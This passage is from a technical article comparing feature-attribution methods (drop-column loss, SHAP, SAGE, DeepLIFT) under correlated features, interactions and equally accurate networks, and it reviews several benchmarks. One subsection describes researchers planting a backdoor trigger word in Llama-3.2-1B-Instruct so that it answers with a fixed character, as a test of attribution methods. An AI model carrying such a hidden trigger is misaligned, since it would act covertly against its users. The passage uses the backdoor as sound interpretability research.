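In the three-feature example, Y = 2·X1 + 1.5·X2 + noise, and X3 is related to Y only through its correlation with X1. The table gives the scores for the best possible network, 2·x1 + 1.5·x2, when that correlation is 0.9. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some rows are in units of the prediction and others are in squared units.

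| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-column loss | 0.76 | 2.25 | 0 | X2 |
| DeepLIFT (mean reference) and marginal SHAP, mean absolute | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0 | X1 |
| Conditional SHAP, mean absolute | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.72 | X2 |
| Marginal SAGE | 4.00 | 2.25 | 0 | X1 |
| Conditional SAGE | 2.38 | 2.25 | 1.62 | X1 |

The drop-column loss of X1 is 4(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between X1 and X3. When ρ exceeds 0.66, this loss is smaller than X2's drop-column loss of 2.25, although X1 has the larger coefficient, because a network trained without X1 can use X3 to replace much of it.

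The correlation does not affect DeepLIFT or marginal SHAP, which give attributions of 2·x1, 1.5·x2 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, the attribution of X1 is 2·x1 − ρ·x3, which has a variance of 4 − 3ρ², so X1 ranks below X2 once ρ passes 0.76. Conditional SAGE gives X1 a score of 4 − 2ρ², so the order changes only at about 0.94.

The two conditional scores use the same conditional averages, but their rankings change at different values of ρ. At ρ = 0.9, X1 contributes 2·x1 to a prediction if it joins before X3 and 2·x1 − 1.8·x3 if it joins after. For some rows these contributions have opposite signs, so they partly cancel when SHAP averages them, before the analyst takes the absolute value or the square. SAGE averages the reductions in loss, 4 and 0.76, which can't cancel because both are positive.

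Gnasso tested nearly the same example. His network computes 2·x1 + x3 and ignores x2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. His version of SAGE measures error relative to the network's full prediction instead of the true outcome. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 rows, the 95% confidence interval for x2's conditional score excluded zero every time, while the interval for its marginal score excluded zero in 5% of the datasets. Both results are correct, since the true conditional score is 1.28 and the true marginal score is 0.

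The conditional intervals were too narrow, however. For the two correlated features, they contained the true score in only 77% and 70% of the datasets. Coverage was similarly poor in another simulation with a correlation of 0.9, and more data didn't improve it. Gnasso recommends scoring features as a group when their correlation is about 0.9 or more. In the three-feature example, dropping X1 and X3 together raises the loss by 4, so the pair ranks above X2 again.

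Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest building such a group one feature at a time. The analyst starts with the feature of interest, adds the remaining feature most correlated with the group, recomputes the drop-column loss, and repeats until the group contains every feature. A sharp rise in the loss when a feature joins shows that the model had been using it in place of the features already dropped.

All of these values apply to perfectly trained networks. Paillard and colleagues showed that the errors of both drop-column loss and SAGE depend on the networks' excess risk. In one experiment in *MinShap* (2026) with small neural networks, drop-column loss flagged irrelevant features as relevant more than half the time.

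### Scores that move in opposite directions

In the three-feature example, only one of the two correlated features affects the outcome. When both do, the result depends on whether their effects reinforce or oppose each other. The table compares two outcomes, each with two features of variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Within each column, both features get the same score.

| Score of each feature | Y = X1 + X2 | Y = X1 − X2 |
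|---|---|---|
| Drop-column loss | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| DeepLIFT and marginal SHAP, mean square | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional SAGE | 1.90 | 0.10 |

For the sum, X1 alone is an excellent predictor because a high X1 usually comes with a high X2. Adding X1 first reduces the squared error by 3.61 and adding it second reduces the error by 0.19, for an average of 1.90. For the difference, X1 alone is almost useless because X2 usually cancels it. Adding X1 first reduces the error by 0.01 and adding it second reduces the error by 0.19, so its drop-column loss (0.19) is nearly twice its SAGE value (0.10).

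Drop-column loss therefore does not always give correlated features less credit than Shapley values do, and Shapley values do not always move toward zero along with it. In two of Verdinelli and Wasserman's four simulations, the Shapley value moved in the opposite direction from drop-column loss as the correlation grew. One of these simulations used Y = 5·cos(W) + 5·cos(Z1) + noise, a curved version of the sum in the table. At a correlation of 1, the two cosine terms would be equal, so their sum would be twice as large as either term and have four times the variance. Each feature's Shapley value would then be double what it is for independent features, while its drop-column loss would be zero.

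### Verdinelli and Wasserman's four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman examine the extremes with a linear model of d features:

Y = β·X1 + γ·X2 + … + γ·Xd + noise.

The importance of X1 can be measured both when the features are independent and when they are exact copies of each other. If the Shapley value is computed from the reduction in loss achieved by the best possible prediction from each subset of features, it equals conditional SAGE for the best possible network.

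| Case | What affects Y | Features | Drop-column loss of X1 | Shapley value of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only X1 (γ = 0) | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | Only X1 (γ = 0) | Exact copies | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | All except X1 (β = 0) | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All except X1 (β = 0) | Exact copies | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

For case 4, Verdinelli and Wasserman give γ²d², which appears to be a mistake. Excluding noise, the outcome's variance is γ²(d − 1)², which the d identical features must share equally.

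The paper concludes that correlation between features can make both drop-column loss and the Shapley value misleading. In case 2, X1 is the only feature in the formula, yet its drop-column loss is zero and its Shapley value is very small when d is large. In case 4, X1 isn't in the formula, but its Shapley value can be large.

Their criticism is weaker than it looks because cases 2 and 4 can produce exactly the same data. With ten features, β = 9 in case 2 and γ = 1 in case 4, the outcome in both cases is nine times the shared value plus noise. The Shapley value of X1 is 8.1 in both, since a score that depends only on the data can't differ between them. Someone can call 8.1 too low in case 2 and too high in case 4 only if they already know which column the formula uses. DeepLIFT and marginal SHAP can distinguish between the columns because they are computed from a particular network. But they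 show which copies that network uses, and the data don't determine which copies a trained network will use.

### Two corrections for correlation

In an earlier paper, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, ask what the drop-column loss of a feature would be if it were independent of all the others and the outcome still depended on the features in the same way. Call the feature of interest W and the rest Z. Their decorrelated measure, in the standardized form they use in 2023, is

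ψ = (1/Var(W)) · ∫∫ (μ(w, z) − μ0(z))² p(w) p(z) dw dz.

Here μ(w, z) is the best prediction, μ0(z) is its average over all values of w, and p(w) and p(z) are the separate distributions of W and Z. Because the formula multiplies these distributions, it pairs every w with every z, including pairs that never occur. In a linear model the result is βj², so the features in the three-feature example score 4, 2.25 and 0 at any correlation below 1.

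The correction has three costs:

- **Extrapolation.** The measure depends on predictions for combinations that are rare or absent in the data, which is the weakness of permutation and marginal SHAP as well. In one simulation, a feature Z1 was close to 3W², so most pairs of W and Z1 never occurred. The decorrelated estimate came out far too low.
- **More bias from the network's errors.** The bias of ordinary drop-column loss is proportional to the square of the error in the predictions, while the bias of the decorrelated version is proportional to the error itself. If that error is 0.1 in suitable units, the biases are on the order of 0.01 and 0.1. A correction exists, but it requires estimating the joint density of the features, which is hardest when they are strongly correlated.
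- **Wide intervals.** As the correlation approaches 1, the confidence interval becomes infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this an honest result, because data with exact copies can't reveal how important one copy is.

In 2021 they reduced these problems by assuming that the effect of W is linear for any given z. By 2023 they recommended the simpler correction from the section on drop-column loss, which divides by the feature's unpredictable variance. This correction avoids the empty regions, but correlation can still distort it when the relationship is curved.

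In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) correct for correlation by transforming the features into new variables that are independent of each other. They measure the importance of those variables, then assign it to the original features according to how strongly each is related to each new variable. For normally distributed features and a linear relationship, the scores add up to the variance the features explain.

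In the three-feature example at ρ = 0.9, the formula from Du and colleagues gives 2.38, 2.25 and 1.62, the same values as conditional SAGE. X3 therefore scores 1.62 under this correction and 0 under the other, although Wasserman helped develop both. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to purpose, and consider measures like drop-column loss suitable for choosing which features to collect or keep, where shared information is redundant. Their own measure is for describing which observed features carry the signal, and they think it can be legitimate there to credit several correlated features for the same information.

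### Interactions

Independent features can also produce different rankings if they interact. Let X1 and X2 be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Y = X1·X2, which has a variance of 1. Without X1, Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever X2 is, so the best prediction is 0 and the loss rises by 1. The same is true without X2. Each feature's drop-column loss therefore equals the whole variance of Y, and the two losses add up to twice that variance.

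In the Shapley calculation for a product of two such features, the first feature added contributes nothing and the second contributes everything. SAGE therefore gives each feature ½. SHAP gives each feature half of every prediction, so the mean absolute SHAP value is also ½. With a product of k such features, drop-column loss still gives each one the full variance, while SAGE gives each one 1/k.

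This can reverse a ranking. Suppose Y = X1·X2 + 0.8·X3, where X3 is another independent feature that takes the values +1 and −1.

| Score | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-column loss | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| SAGE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| SHAP, mean absolute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Drop-column loss indicates that X3 is the measurement to give up if an analyst can give up only one. But X3 ranks first when features are ranked by how much of the variation they account for, because the other two have to share credit.

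DeepLIFT's result depends on how the network computes the product x1·x2. Each feature averages 0, so a mean reference sets both features to a value that never occurs in the data. The functions |x1 + x2| − 1 and 1 − |x1 − x2| both equal x1·x2 for all four possible inputs, and a ReLU network can compute either one. But at the reference, the first returns −1 and the second returns 1. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule assigns each feature a contribution of 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

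*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* combines an interaction with a correlated stand-in. Z and W are independent normal features, the outcome is Z·W plus noise, and a third feature Q has a correlation of ρ with Z but isn't in the formula. None of the three helps predict the outcome on its own. At ρ = 0.9, the drop-column losses of Z, W and Q are 0.19, 1 and 0, while their Shapley values are 0.23, 0.635 and 0.135. Q gets Shapley credit because it helps predict the outcome when W is known and Z isn't. The paper argues that this credit isn't an error, since the Shapley value is supposed to divide shared information.

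### Different networks, equal accuracy

When two columns are exact duplicates, rankings can change even if the data and the accuracy stay the same. With the duplicated usage columns A and B, any network of the form w·A + (1 − w)·B predicts perfectly, and DeepLIFT and marginal SHAP assign attributions in proportion to w and 1 − w. For the network 3·A − 2·B, B gets a negative attribution when usage is above average, although higher usage always means a higher outcome. For all these networks, both columns have a drop-column loss of zero and equal conditional SHAP attributions.

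A Rashomon set is the set of all models that perform about equally well. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's definition, under which a model belongs to the set if its loss is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's loss. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici also proposed measuring how much a feature's importance varies over the set.

The three-feature example makes this variation easy to calculate. Consider the networks

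f(x) = 2(1 − w)·x1 + 2w·x3 + 1.5·x2,

which move a share w of the weight from X1 to X3. Their loss exceeds the best possible loss by 8w²(1 − ρ). Suppose the analyst tolerates an extra loss of 0.05. At ρ = 0.9, w can be anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25. The weight on X1 then ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 and the weight on X3 from −0.5 to 0.5, so even the sign of X3's attribution is undetermined. At ρ = 0.99, w can be as high as 0.79. That network has a weight of 0.42 on X1 and 1.58 on X3, so DeepLIFT and marginal SHAP would rank the irrelevant feature first.

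This also happens with real models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly the same accuracy gave the same features attributions of opposite sign, and no diagnostic could predict when this would happen. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained each model with different random seeds and compared the five features with the highest SHAP scores. It measured overlap as the number of features two lists shared divided by the number that appeared in either list. The average overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a neural network, so two training runs of the network typically agreed on two or three of the top five features.

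*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. In the duplicate-column example, a faithful ranking must put A first for one network and B first for another, so it isn't stable. Keeping the same ranking for every network means either misdescribing some of them or leaving A and B tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

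The same paper compares methods on 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset with 435 pairs of features. The order was unstable for 41% of the pairs with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, and for 92% with an approximation of SAGE, which is based on loss. A loss-based score therefore doesn't guarantee a more stable ranking, particularly if the software estimates it by sampling.

### How much explanations disagree in practice

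For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-one said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features were at the top, in what order, and with what sign, but 24 thought the scores themselves weren't comparable between methods.

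The team based six measures of agreement on these concerns. The last column shows the results for the drop-column and marginal SHAP rankings of the three-feature example at ρ = 0.9, using the top two features where a measure requires a cutoff.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that are in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 0 |
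| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | Not applicable |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | Not applicable |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

The two methods agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure. The measures that use signs don't apply because drop-column loss doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction.

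Krishna and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP, four gradient-based methods and LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple linear model. On a network that predicted a criminal risk score from seven features of a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a network that classified news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, the methods agreed more when they scored large patches than when they scored single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 for patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001 for pixels.

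The team also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on the criminal risk data, but they think most of it comes from different reference values rather than from some explanations being worse. Plain gradients measure how sensitive a prediction is to a feature, gradient × input measures the feature's effect relative to zero, and SHAP measures it relative to the average. To test this, they generated data from sums of separate effects, trained 200 networks for each setting, and calculated how closely each feature's attributions followed its true effects across 1,000 test rows.

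Data preparation made a large difference. When the team rescaled each numerical feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and gave each category its own column, most methods agreed closely with the truth and with each other. The exceptions were plain gradients and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. Without rescaling, methods with a reference of zero did worse, especially for curved effects. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients recovered when they used the feature averages as their reference, and then differed little from the methods based on Shapley values.

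Correlation ignores a constant shift, though, so it can miss differences that change a ranking. For a feature centered on 2, the attributions x and x − 2 have a correlation of 1. But at x = 2 they are 2 and 0, which can move the feature from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Koenen and Wright found this difference when they used the ten largest attributions for each row to separate ten relevant features from ten irrelevant ones. Methods with a single mean reference did clearly worse than those based on Shapley values, despite having almost the same correlations with the true effects. Plain gradients did well, although they had failed the correlation test.

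The simulations had no correlated features or interactions, the two conditions under which the methods differed most in the calculations above. The results support the view that reference values explain much of the disagreement between DeepLIFT and SHAP on additive data. They don't show that the methods would agree on ordinary data, and neither this study nor the one by Krishna and colleagues measured drop-column loss.

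*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimates of Shapley values with a simpler score, the average change in a network's predictions after masking one column. The networks make predictions from several linked database tables. The rankings were often very similar, more so when the network predicted a number than when it predicted a class. The team concludes that masking can often replace the Shapley estimates, which take more computation. This result doesn't extend to drop-column loss, because masking, like mean replacement, involves no retraining, and the masking score doesn't measure whether the predictions get better or worse.

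In a study of tumor fragments, González retrained the network and found that it did not need the feature that received most of the SHAP credit.

### Body measurements and diabetes

In *A full pipeline of diagnosis and prognosis the risk of chronic diseases* (2022), Jafari, Shohaimi and colleagues applied both drop-column and Shapley scores to strongly correlated features. They trained a neural network to identify type 2 diabetes in 10,047 people from Ravansar, Iran, using sex, age, height, weight, waist, hips and body mass index (BMI). They measured performance with the C-index, the chance that the model gives a person with diabetes a higher risk than a person without it.

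Removing waist circumference and retraining lowered the C-index by 0.07, and removing weight lowered it by 0.06. The drop for weight can't reflect lost information, because BMI is weight divided by height squared, and a network that still has BMI and height can calculate weight exactly. With perfect training, the drop-column losses of weight, height and BMI would all be zero. The 0.06 must therefore come from imperfect training, such as variation between runs or difficulty learning the formula. This makes the study's ranking of waist above weight unreliable. The global SHAP ranking, by contrast, put BMI first and waist second.

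The team also looked at a man with a waist of 133 centimeters and hips of 150, both far above the median. They argue that removing either measurement would barely change his predicted risk, because the two are strongly correlated (about 0.86) and the retrained network would rely on the one that remains. To avoid this, they trained networks on all 128 subsets of the seven features and calculated Shapley values for his prediction. Hips had the largest effect of any feature, −0.51, and waist had an effect of +0.34.

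Jafari and colleagues expected his large hips to increase his risk further, but the Shapley value has the opposite sign. A plausible reason is that the network's prediction depends on waist size relative to hip size. In their plots, people with a small waist relative to their hips had the lowest risk, so for a given waist, larger hips would lower the prediction. This resembles the outcome X1 − X2 above, in which two correlated features have opposing effects.

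They conclude that Shapley values accurately show each feature's importance even when features are correlated, but the four cases show that this isn't true in general. Shapley values do show that the two measurements carry information that removing one feature at a time would hide, but each one's value depends on which other body measurements are in the table.

### Expected divergences

The table assumes well-trained networks except where it states otherwise. DeepLIFT uses the feature averages as its reference unless the row specifies another one.

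| Condition | Drop-column loss | DeepLIFT and marginal SHAP | Conditional SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network, independent features with the same shape | Coefficient × spread | Same order | Same order |
| A feature with rare but large effects | High | Low by mean absolute value, high by mean square | High |
| DeepLIFT reference of zero, feature centered far from zero | No change | DeepLIFT score rises, SHAP doesn't change | No change |
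| The network uses one of two correlated features | Low for the used feature, zero for the other | Full credit for the used feature, zero for the other | Credit for both |
| Correlated features with reinforcing effects | Falls as the correlation rises | No change | Rises |
| Correlated features with opposing effects | Falls | No change | Falls, and can be lower than drop-column loss |
| Two features matter only in combination | Each gets the whole joint effect | SHAP gives each half, DeepLIFT depends on the network's structure | Each gets half |
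| Exact duplicates | Zero for both | Depends on which copy the network uses | Equal shares |
| An overfitted, irrelevant feature | Zero or negative | Positive | Negative on test data |

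## Tests on data where the relevant features are known

When methods rank features differently on real data, researchers can rarely tell which ranking is right, because they don't know which features matter. So they also test the methods on artificial data. They choose a formula, generate rows from it, train a network on those rows, and compare each method's scores with the correct answer. Some researchers skip the training and set the network's weights by hand, so they know exactly how it computes its predictions.

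Both kinds of test need a definition of the correct answer. A feature can "matter" in several senses, so a method can rank first under one definition and last under another even though the importance scores it gives are the same.

### Four definitions of a relevant feature

Two features are enough to distinguish the main definitions. One is X3 from the three-feature example, in a network that computes x1 + x3 + 1.5·x2 and so uses X3 as a stand-in for X1. The other is the reading from a microphone that picks up only background noise, while another microphone picks up a voice plus that noise. The outcome is the voice signal, and the best prediction is the voice-plus-noise reading minus the noise reading. The noise reading is unrelated to the voice, but the network needs it to remove the noise. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

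| Definition of a relevant feature | X3 as a stand-in | Second microphone |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was generated from it | No | No |
| It is associated with the outcome on its own | Yes | No |
| It adds information once the other features are known | No | Yes |
| The network uses it | Yes | Yes |

DeepLIFT and marginal SHAP give credit to both X3 and the second microphone, so they are right under the last definition. The ideal drop-column loss is zero for X3. For the second microphone, it is 0.5 if the voice and the noise each have a variance of 1, because the best prediction from the first microphone alone has a squared error of 0.5. Drop-column loss is therefore right under the third definition. Under the first definition, all three methods are wrong about the second microphone.

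Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested attribution methods on data that contain suppressors. They count a feature as important only if it is associated with the outcome, so any credit given to a suppressor counts as an error. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that make this error, including permutation importance, integrated gradients, and both marginal and conditional SHAP. DeepLIFT also makes it, because in a linear network DeepLIFT's attribution to a feature is the feature's weight times the feature's difference from the reference.

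Whether this is a flaw depends on what the analyst wants to know. A biologist who takes a high score to mean that a gene is linked to a disease could spend months studying a suppressor. But an engineer who removed the second microphone because it scored zero would make the predictions much worse.

*GECOBench*, a test on text with the language model BERT, also defines correct features by their association with the outcome. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) were among the better methods, but both were less accurate than Pattern Variant, which has a theoretical justification under that definition.

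### What complete attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proves that some questions about a network have a clear answer that no complete and linear attributions contain. Complete attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linear here means that when a network adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

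Suppose a network has a single feature, whose value is 5, and we want to know whether raising it slightly would raise the prediction. In the background data, the feature is 0 in half of the rows and 10 in the other half. The table gives the predictions of two such networks, which follow straight lines between the points in the table.

| Feature value | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
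| Network A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Network B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The argument has four steps:

1. Both networks predict 3 for the actual input.
2. Both have an average prediction of 1 over the background data.
3. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 3 − 1 = 2 in both networks.
4. Raising the feature from 5 to 6 raises A's prediction by 1 and lowers B's by 1.

Someone who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both networks, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Answering at random doesn't help. If they say "it rises" with probability q, they are right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

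With more features, we can add the same effects of the extra features to both networks, and linearity keeps the first feature's attribution at 2. The theorem requires that the class of models include functions that bend like these, a condition ReLU networks easily meet. It also requires that the background data include values away from the input, so that we can change a network's average prediction without changing its behavior near the input.

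The theorem covers several questions that people often use attributions to answer, including how a prediction responds to changes near the input, whether the network depends on a feature it should ignore, and what a rejected applicant could change to get accepted (recourse). The feature would also get an attribution of 2 in a third network that predicts 3 for every value between 4 and 6 and otherwise resembles A, although the feature has no effect in that range.

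In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's difference from its average gives the feature's slope, so the attribution shows which way the prediction will move when the feature changes. For very small changes in a network's input, the gradient shows this direction. For larger changes, the analyst can run the network on the altered input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because repeated runs of the network can then outperform more complex attribution methods.

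The theorem proves that misleading networks exist, but not how often training produces them. SHAP also still does what it was designed to do, which is to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction. The paper's examples are SHAP and integrated gradients, but DeepLIFT also fails on the two networks above, giving the feature an attribution of 3 in both when the reference is 0. The theorem doesn't cover drop-column loss because drop-column loss doesn't explain single predictions.

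### Networks built by hand

When an attribution method scores poorly on a trained network, the cause may be the method or the network. XAI-Units removes this ambiguity by using small networks whose weights Lee and colleagues set by hand, so that each network has one known behavior. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers on the same data. They ran each test five times with 1,000 test rows. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions. "Shapley sampling" in the table means permutation sampling.

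| Behavior | Network | DeepLIFT | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Trained | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Conflicting features | Hand-built | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| | Trained | 0.061 | 0.574 | 0.068 |
| Interacting features | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| | Trained | 0.089 | 0.131 | 0.074 |
| Logical AND | Hand-built | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
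| | Trained | 0.045 | 0.187 | 0.045 |

All three methods are accurate for a weighted sum, as expected from the calculations in the previous section. The other rows are harder to interpret because the errors depend on how the team defined the correct attributions.

In the test of conflicting features, each of ten numbers has a switch that can cancel its effect. The team compares this to a normal temperature, which is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Suppose a number would add 1 to the prediction, but its switch cancels that effect and the prediction stays at 0. The benchmark turns on the number first and the switch second, so the correct attributions are 1 for the number and −1 for the switch.

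DeepLIFT gives both features 0 because the hidden unit is inactive for both the reference and the actual input. The team used Captum, which supports only DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. The RevealCancel rule would give ½ and −½. Exact Shapley values would be the same, because the number raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. These scores are off by ½ where DeepLIFT's are off by 1, so their squared error is a quarter of DeepLIFT's 0.175, or about 0.044. Most of the 0.055 error for Shapley sampling therefore comes from the benchmark's choice of order, and only a little from sampling noise.

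Kernel SHAP estimates the same Shapley values, so nearly all of its error of 0.470 must come from the estimation. Lee and colleagues attribute this error to fitting a linear regression to a nonlinear network. That can't be the whole explanation, because nonlinearity causes error only when too few subsets are sampled.

The team doesn't report its sample size, but Captum's default is 25 samples for both methods. A sample is one subset of the features in Kernel SHAP and a whole order of the features in Shapley sampling. If the team used the defaults, Kernel SHAP estimated 20 scores from 25 subsets, while Shapley sampling used about 475. The gap between the two methods would then be mostly due to the amount of computation each used.

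The choice of order also affects the test of interacting features, this time in DeepLIFT's favor. In this test, a category determines a number's weight. Suppose the weight is 2 in category 0 and 5 in category 1, and the input is the number 1 in category 1. The benchmark changes the category first, which has no effect because the number is still 0, so the correct attributions are 5 for the number and 0 for the category. DeepLIFT gives exactly these values on the hand-built network. The Shapley values are 3.5 and 1.5, which the benchmark counts as errors. If the benchmark had changed the number first, as it does for conflicting features, the correct attributions would have been 2 for the number and 3 for the category, and the Shapley values would have been closer than DeepLIFT's.

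On trained networks, DeepLIFT's error for conflicting features fell to about the same level as Shapley sampling's. The team suggests that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer of them become completely inactive. But these networks had learned the formula only approximately, with a mean squared prediction error of 0.160 in this test, so some of the error in the attributions may come from the networks.

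Another test measured how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. On trained networks, the average score was 17.5 for DeepLIFT, 4.7 for Kernel SHAP and 1.0 for Shapley sampling, where lower is more stable. DeepLIFT may therefore give noticeably different attributions for two nearly identical customers.

The benchmark also includes images of shapes on textured backgrounds, where the correct region is the shape. In a convolutional network, DeepLIFT placed 94% of its attribution inside the shape when every shape appeared equally often with every background. When some shapes usually appeared with particular backgrounds, the share fell to 52%. The network had learned to recognize the backgrounds, and an accurate explanation should assign them some of the attribution, so the lower share doesn't mean that DeepLIFT did worse.

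### A planted trigger word

Lee and colleagues also planted a known cause in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by training it to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the rare English word "Bumfuzzle". They made two versions that always responded to the trigger. The second had stronger training on it and lost much of its general ability, scoring 8% on school mathematics problems, compared with about 50% for the original model. The table shows how much of the attribution fell on the trigger word, where 1 is a perfect score.

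| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The simplest method did best, but this test suits it because one word determines the reply, so only removing that word changes the reply. If the prompt contained the trigger twice, removing one copy would probably have no effect, and each copy would score zero, as duplicate columns do under drop-column loss.

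The low scores for the first version are harder to explain, since it responded to the trigger just as reliably. Other words in the prompt may also have affected how probable the reply was, in which case they should receive some of the importance. The team didn't test DeepLIFT on the language models. Because Shapley sampling requires more computation, the team used only 100 prompts for it, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

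### Credit for pure noise

A less demanding test is whether a method gives low scores to features that are pure noise. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated three datasets with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Each row has a score for each class, and its label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added.

- In the linear task, the scores are weighted sums of five features.
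- In the sparse nonlinear task, they are sin(x0) + x1², x2·x3 + x4, and cos(x0 + x1) + x3².
- In the interaction task, they are x0·x1 + x2, x3·x4 + x5, and x0·x3 + x1·x4.

The other 14 or 15 features are unrelated to the label. The table shows the share of the total absolute attribution that each method gave these features, averaged over four repetitions. Katakam used 200 background rows for Deep SHAP.

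| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| Deep SHAP | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| LIME | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| Gradient × input | 30% | 46% | 54% |
| Equal scores for all features | 75% | 75% | 70% |

Deep SHAP did better than giving every feature the same score would, but it gave half of its attribution to irrelevant features in the interaction task. Its rankings matched the correct ones only moderately, with average rank correlations of 0.64, 0.51 and 0.47 for the three tasks.

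Deep SHAP may have described the networks accurately despite these numbers. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks classified every training row correctly but only about 85% of the test rows. Katakam attributes the test errors to random noise in the labels. But a network can match every noisy training label only by memorizing some of the noise, and the irrelevant features make that easier. If the networks relied on those features, as in the overfitted example 2·x1 + 0.5·x9, an accurate method has to give the features credit.

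Katakam scored only correctly classified rows, to avoid cases where the network had used the wrong features. This doesn't exclude all such cases, because a network can use irrelevant features and still predict the right class.

Katakam's definition of the correct attributions in the nonlinear tasks also causes a problem. It multiplies the gradient of the true class score by the feature's difference from its average. At x0 = π/2, sin(x0) peaks and its gradient is zero, so the correct attribution under this definition is zero. SHAP would give x0 substantial credit there, because sin(x0) is 1, well above its average. This affects the rank correlations but not the shares in the table, because noise features have a correct score of zero under either definition.

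The best method in the table, AGOP-IxG, was also Katakam's own. It multiplies each gradient by a matrix that emphasizes directions in which the network's output changes strongly across the training data, and then multiplies the result by the feature's difference from its average. The correct attributions in the nonlinear tasks have a similar form, which may have helped. But gradient × input has that form too and did worse than Deep SHAP on every measure, so the form isn't the whole explanation. The matrix probably also brings the scores closer to the correct attributions by removing small, inconsistent effects, though it could hide a feature that the network uses for a particular row. AGOP-IxG was not the best method in Katakam's tests on real data.

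The features in these datasets are independent. Fluri (2024), in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, also varied the correlation between features, and found that the methods worked well when it was low but got considerably worse as it rose. Adding irrelevant features made little difference. DeepLIFT had the highest predictive power, meaning the closest match to the known answer, in most settings, while Shapley sampling did better in the more complex ones. However, DeepLIFT did worse on infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the change in a network's output when its inputs change.

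### A simulation with drop-column loss

Ewald and colleagues included drop-column loss and SAGE in a simulation with five features. X1, X3 and X5 are independent, with a variance of 1. X2 is almost an exact copy of X1, and X4 is X3 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome is

Y = X4 + X5 + X4·X5 + noise.

The ideal drop-column losses follow from this formula. Without X5, the best prediction is X4, and the squared error rises by the average of (1 + X4)²·X5², which is 2.01. Without X4, a model can use X3 instead, so the added error comes only from the small difference between X3 and X4. The squared error then rises by the average of (1 + X5)² times 0.01, which is 0.02.

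| Feature | In the formula? | Associated with Y on its own? | Ideal drop-column loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | No | No | 0 |
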